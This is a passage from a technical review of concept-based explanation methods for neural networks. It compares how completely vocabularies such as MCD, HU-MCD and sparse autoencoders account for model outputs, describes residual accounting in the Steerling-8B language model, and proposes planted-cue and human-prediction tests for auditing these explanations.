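| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
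| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The fully random explanation had a score error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883. Four of the seven methods had score errors at least that large. ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' own method, chooses concepts for their completeness as measured with the trained network.

The sparse autoencoder also did fairly well at explaining a network that estimates people's ages, with an average error of 3.67 years compared with 32.6 for CDISCO. MCD did better on a classifier that predicts the CelebA attributes, with a score error of 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder.

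Five of the methods find separate concepts for each class, using only images of that class. Kumar and Ahuja think this is one reason for the large errors, because "zebra" concepts learned from zebras give unreliable values for a photograph of a teapot. A method used only to explain the winning class doesn't have to predict other classes' scores, but explaining why the network classified an image as "zebra" rather than "horse" requires correct scores for both. SURF applies only to a network's last layer, so it can't test concepts found in earlier layers.

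### Accounting for the remainder

Some methods, such as MCD and HU-MCD, recover a network's scores exactly by adding a remainder that contains whatever the concepts miss. These two split the activations before the last layer into a part for each concept and a part perpendicular to all of them. Because the last layer is linear, the contributions of these parts add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Kumar and Ahuja object that such a remainder has no meaning a reader could use. Its size is still worth reporting because it shows how much of a given output the vocabulary leaves unexplained.

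Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built this accounting into a language model with 8 billion parameters, called Steerling-8B. Before the final layer, the model splits its internal representation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,000 concepts that the researchers had labelled in the training text. The unknown part u is a weighted sum of about 100,000 directions that the model learned without labels, and ε is the residual. If W_y is the final layer's weight vector for a word or word fragment y, the score for y is exactly

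k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

The researchers measure the concepts' share by adding the absolute values of the known and unknown concepts' contributions, then dividing by that sum plus the absolute value of the residual. For example, if the known concepts contribute 2, the unknown ones 5 and the residual −1, the score is 6 and the concepts' share is (2 + 5)/(2 + 5 + 1) = 87.5 percent.

| Stage of training | Share of concepts | Share of residual |
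|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After a further stage with more mathematics and code | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 10.7% |

These shares combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't show how much of the output comes from concepts defined beforehand. In the example above, those concepts would account for only a quarter. Training makes the unknown part capture whatever the labelled concepts miss, so it is also a kind of remainder, though a more organised one.

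Unknown concepts can be named afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), a post by the company that built the model, names each one from the words whose scores it raises most. The concepts include British spelling, the word "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. On a coherence measure from 0 to 1, most unknown concepts scored between about 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts.

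The explanation doesn't always become clearer as the concepts' share grows. During the last stage of training, the measure of overlap between the known and unknown parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86. The more these parts overlap, the less meaningful it is to credit an output to one rather than the other.

The residual may also matter more than its share suggests. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving it out of a smaller test model, which raises the concepts' share to 100 percent by definition, but they kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much. Guide Labs' announcement of its model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both can be true if the model needs the residual while it learns, or for tasks that those benchmarks don't cover. An auditor should therefore repeat the removal on the inputs that matter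 for the audit.

An existing classifier's scores can be broken down in a similar way without retraining it. If the network is split just before a linear last layer, subtracting the constant and the concepts' contributions from a class score leaves the contribution of everything the concepts miss. Sorting images by the size of this remainder shows where to look for a missing concept.

### Planting a cue that the analyst doesn't know about

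A vocabulary can score well on completeness and still omit a rare shortcut. Suppose a hospital tag appears in 2 percent of X-rays and raises a network's score by 5, and the network's scores across all X-rays have a standard deviation of 5. A vocabulary that captures everything except the tag has an average squared error of 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, compared with a variance of 25, so it explains 98 percent of the variation even though it is off by 5 on every tagged X-ray.

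A completeness test can also miss a common shortcut if the shortcut always appears with a listed concept. If every X-ray of a young child has a tag and no other X-ray does, "hand of a young child" predicts the network's output as well as "tag" would, so completeness is perfect on the original images even if the network uses only the tag. Adding the tag to adults' X-rays reveals the missing concept, because the network's output changes while the prediction from the listed concept stays the same.

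A planted-cue test makes use of this:

1. One researcher adds a cue to the training images of one class and trains a network on them.
2. The same researcher adds the cue to other images to confirm that the network relies on it.
3. Someone who doesn't know about the cue builds a vocabulary for this network, and another for a network trained without the cue.
4. The first researcher checks whether the cue is in the vocabulary for the flawed network, and whether the vocabulary predicts what happens when the cue is added or removed.

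The network trained without the cue is a control. If "tag" also appears in that network's vocabulary, finding it in the flawed network's vocabulary proves little.

Several studies described earlier carried out parts of this test, but none tested a whole procedure, from the list of candidates to the finished vocabulary. Adebayo and colleagues left the planted hospital tag off their list of medical concepts, but they tested that fixed list, not a procedure that could have added to it. Choi and Lim's sparse autoencoder found planted biases without a list, but it searched the dataset rather than a network trained on it. Tokas and colleagues used their coloured blocks to test importance scores, not to see whether a method would find the blocks.

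Finding a suspicious concept in an ordinary network is weaker evidence. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced HU-MCD in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) and found "human hands" among its concepts for the class "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs they photograph. Nobody had planted the hands, so there was no record of how much the network relied on them or how many other shortcuts the method missed.

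A planted-cue test has to be repeated with different cues before it provides much evidence about a procedure. Even if a procedure finds all ten planted cues, its true success rate could be as low as 74 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The cues should also vary in kind. A tag or a coloured block occupies one place and has a clear outline, which suits methods that divide images into regions. A change in blur or lighting would be a harder test and would more closely resemble the shortcuts that an analyst is likely to overlook.

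### Whether people can predict the network

The most direct test with people is to show them new inputs and ask them to predict the network's output, with and without the vocabulary. When Ramaswamy and colleagues did this, participants given concepts did barely better than those who saw only examples. Many studies instead use the easier test of whether people recognise the concepts.

Grobrügge and colleagues ran a study of this kind. They showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and five groups of example regions, each group representing a concept. Participants chose the group the highlighted region belonged to and said which concepts they could recognise. The last column counts a concept as recognisable only if the participant also described it differently from the other concepts in the same question.

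| Method | Correct group chosen | Concepts recognised | Recognised and described differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

HU-MCD probably did better because it finds concepts with the Segment Anything Model, which divides images into objects and parts much as people do. MCD's concepts were often recognisable but hard to tell apart. People need to be able to match regions to concepts to use an explanation. But participants in this study didn't have to predict an output, so the results show that HU-MCD's concepts are easier to understand but not whether they help people understand the network.

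Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names made sense to people. Annotators saw the words most closely associated with a concept and rated how well different names fitted, from 1 to 5. Names written by a language model averaged 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50, while deliberately wrong names averaged 2.72 or less. These ratings are good evidence that the names are understandable but, as with HU-MCD, they don't show that a reader could use the names to anticipate what the model will write.

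More understandable concepts can be less complete. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD had smaller errors than MCD on both of SURF's measures, but Kumar and Ahuja found that MCD did better with more concepts. A user who wants a short explanation can therefore choose HU-MCD, the more understandable of the two, without giving up completeness. Someone who wants to recover the outputs as closely as possible may prefer MCD.

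The number of concepts can also understate how long an explanation is. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions. With 20 directions per concept, five concepts describe an image with 100 numbers, though the reader sees only five names. A fair comparison of completeness should count directions as well as concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest adding concepts until the errors stop falling. This works for MCD and HU-MCD, but the sparse autoencoder's errors fell at first and then fluctuated, so it had no clear stopping point. The method also only finds the point where more concepts stop reducing the errors, and people may reach their limit with far fewer. Steerling-8B uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each word or word fragment. Those 160 concepts are a tiny part of its vocabulary but still far more than a reader can check.

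*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues) automates the prediction test by having a language model take the reader's place, which makes it practical to compare many vocabularies. The automated test is less suited to choosing a vocabulary's length, since a language model does not tire when given hundreds of concepts. It makes sense to use it to narrow the choice to two or three vocabularies and then test those on people.

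Such a test should include a group that sees only examples and another that gets an equal number of irrelevant concepts. It should also include some inputs that the network misclassifies, because otherwise participants can do well by naming the correct class without learning anything about the network. The test needs to be fairly large, since detecting an improvement from 60 to 65 percent correct takes about 1,500 answers per group, and more if each person gives many answers. The HU-MCD study, which tested for much larger differences, had 205 answers per method.
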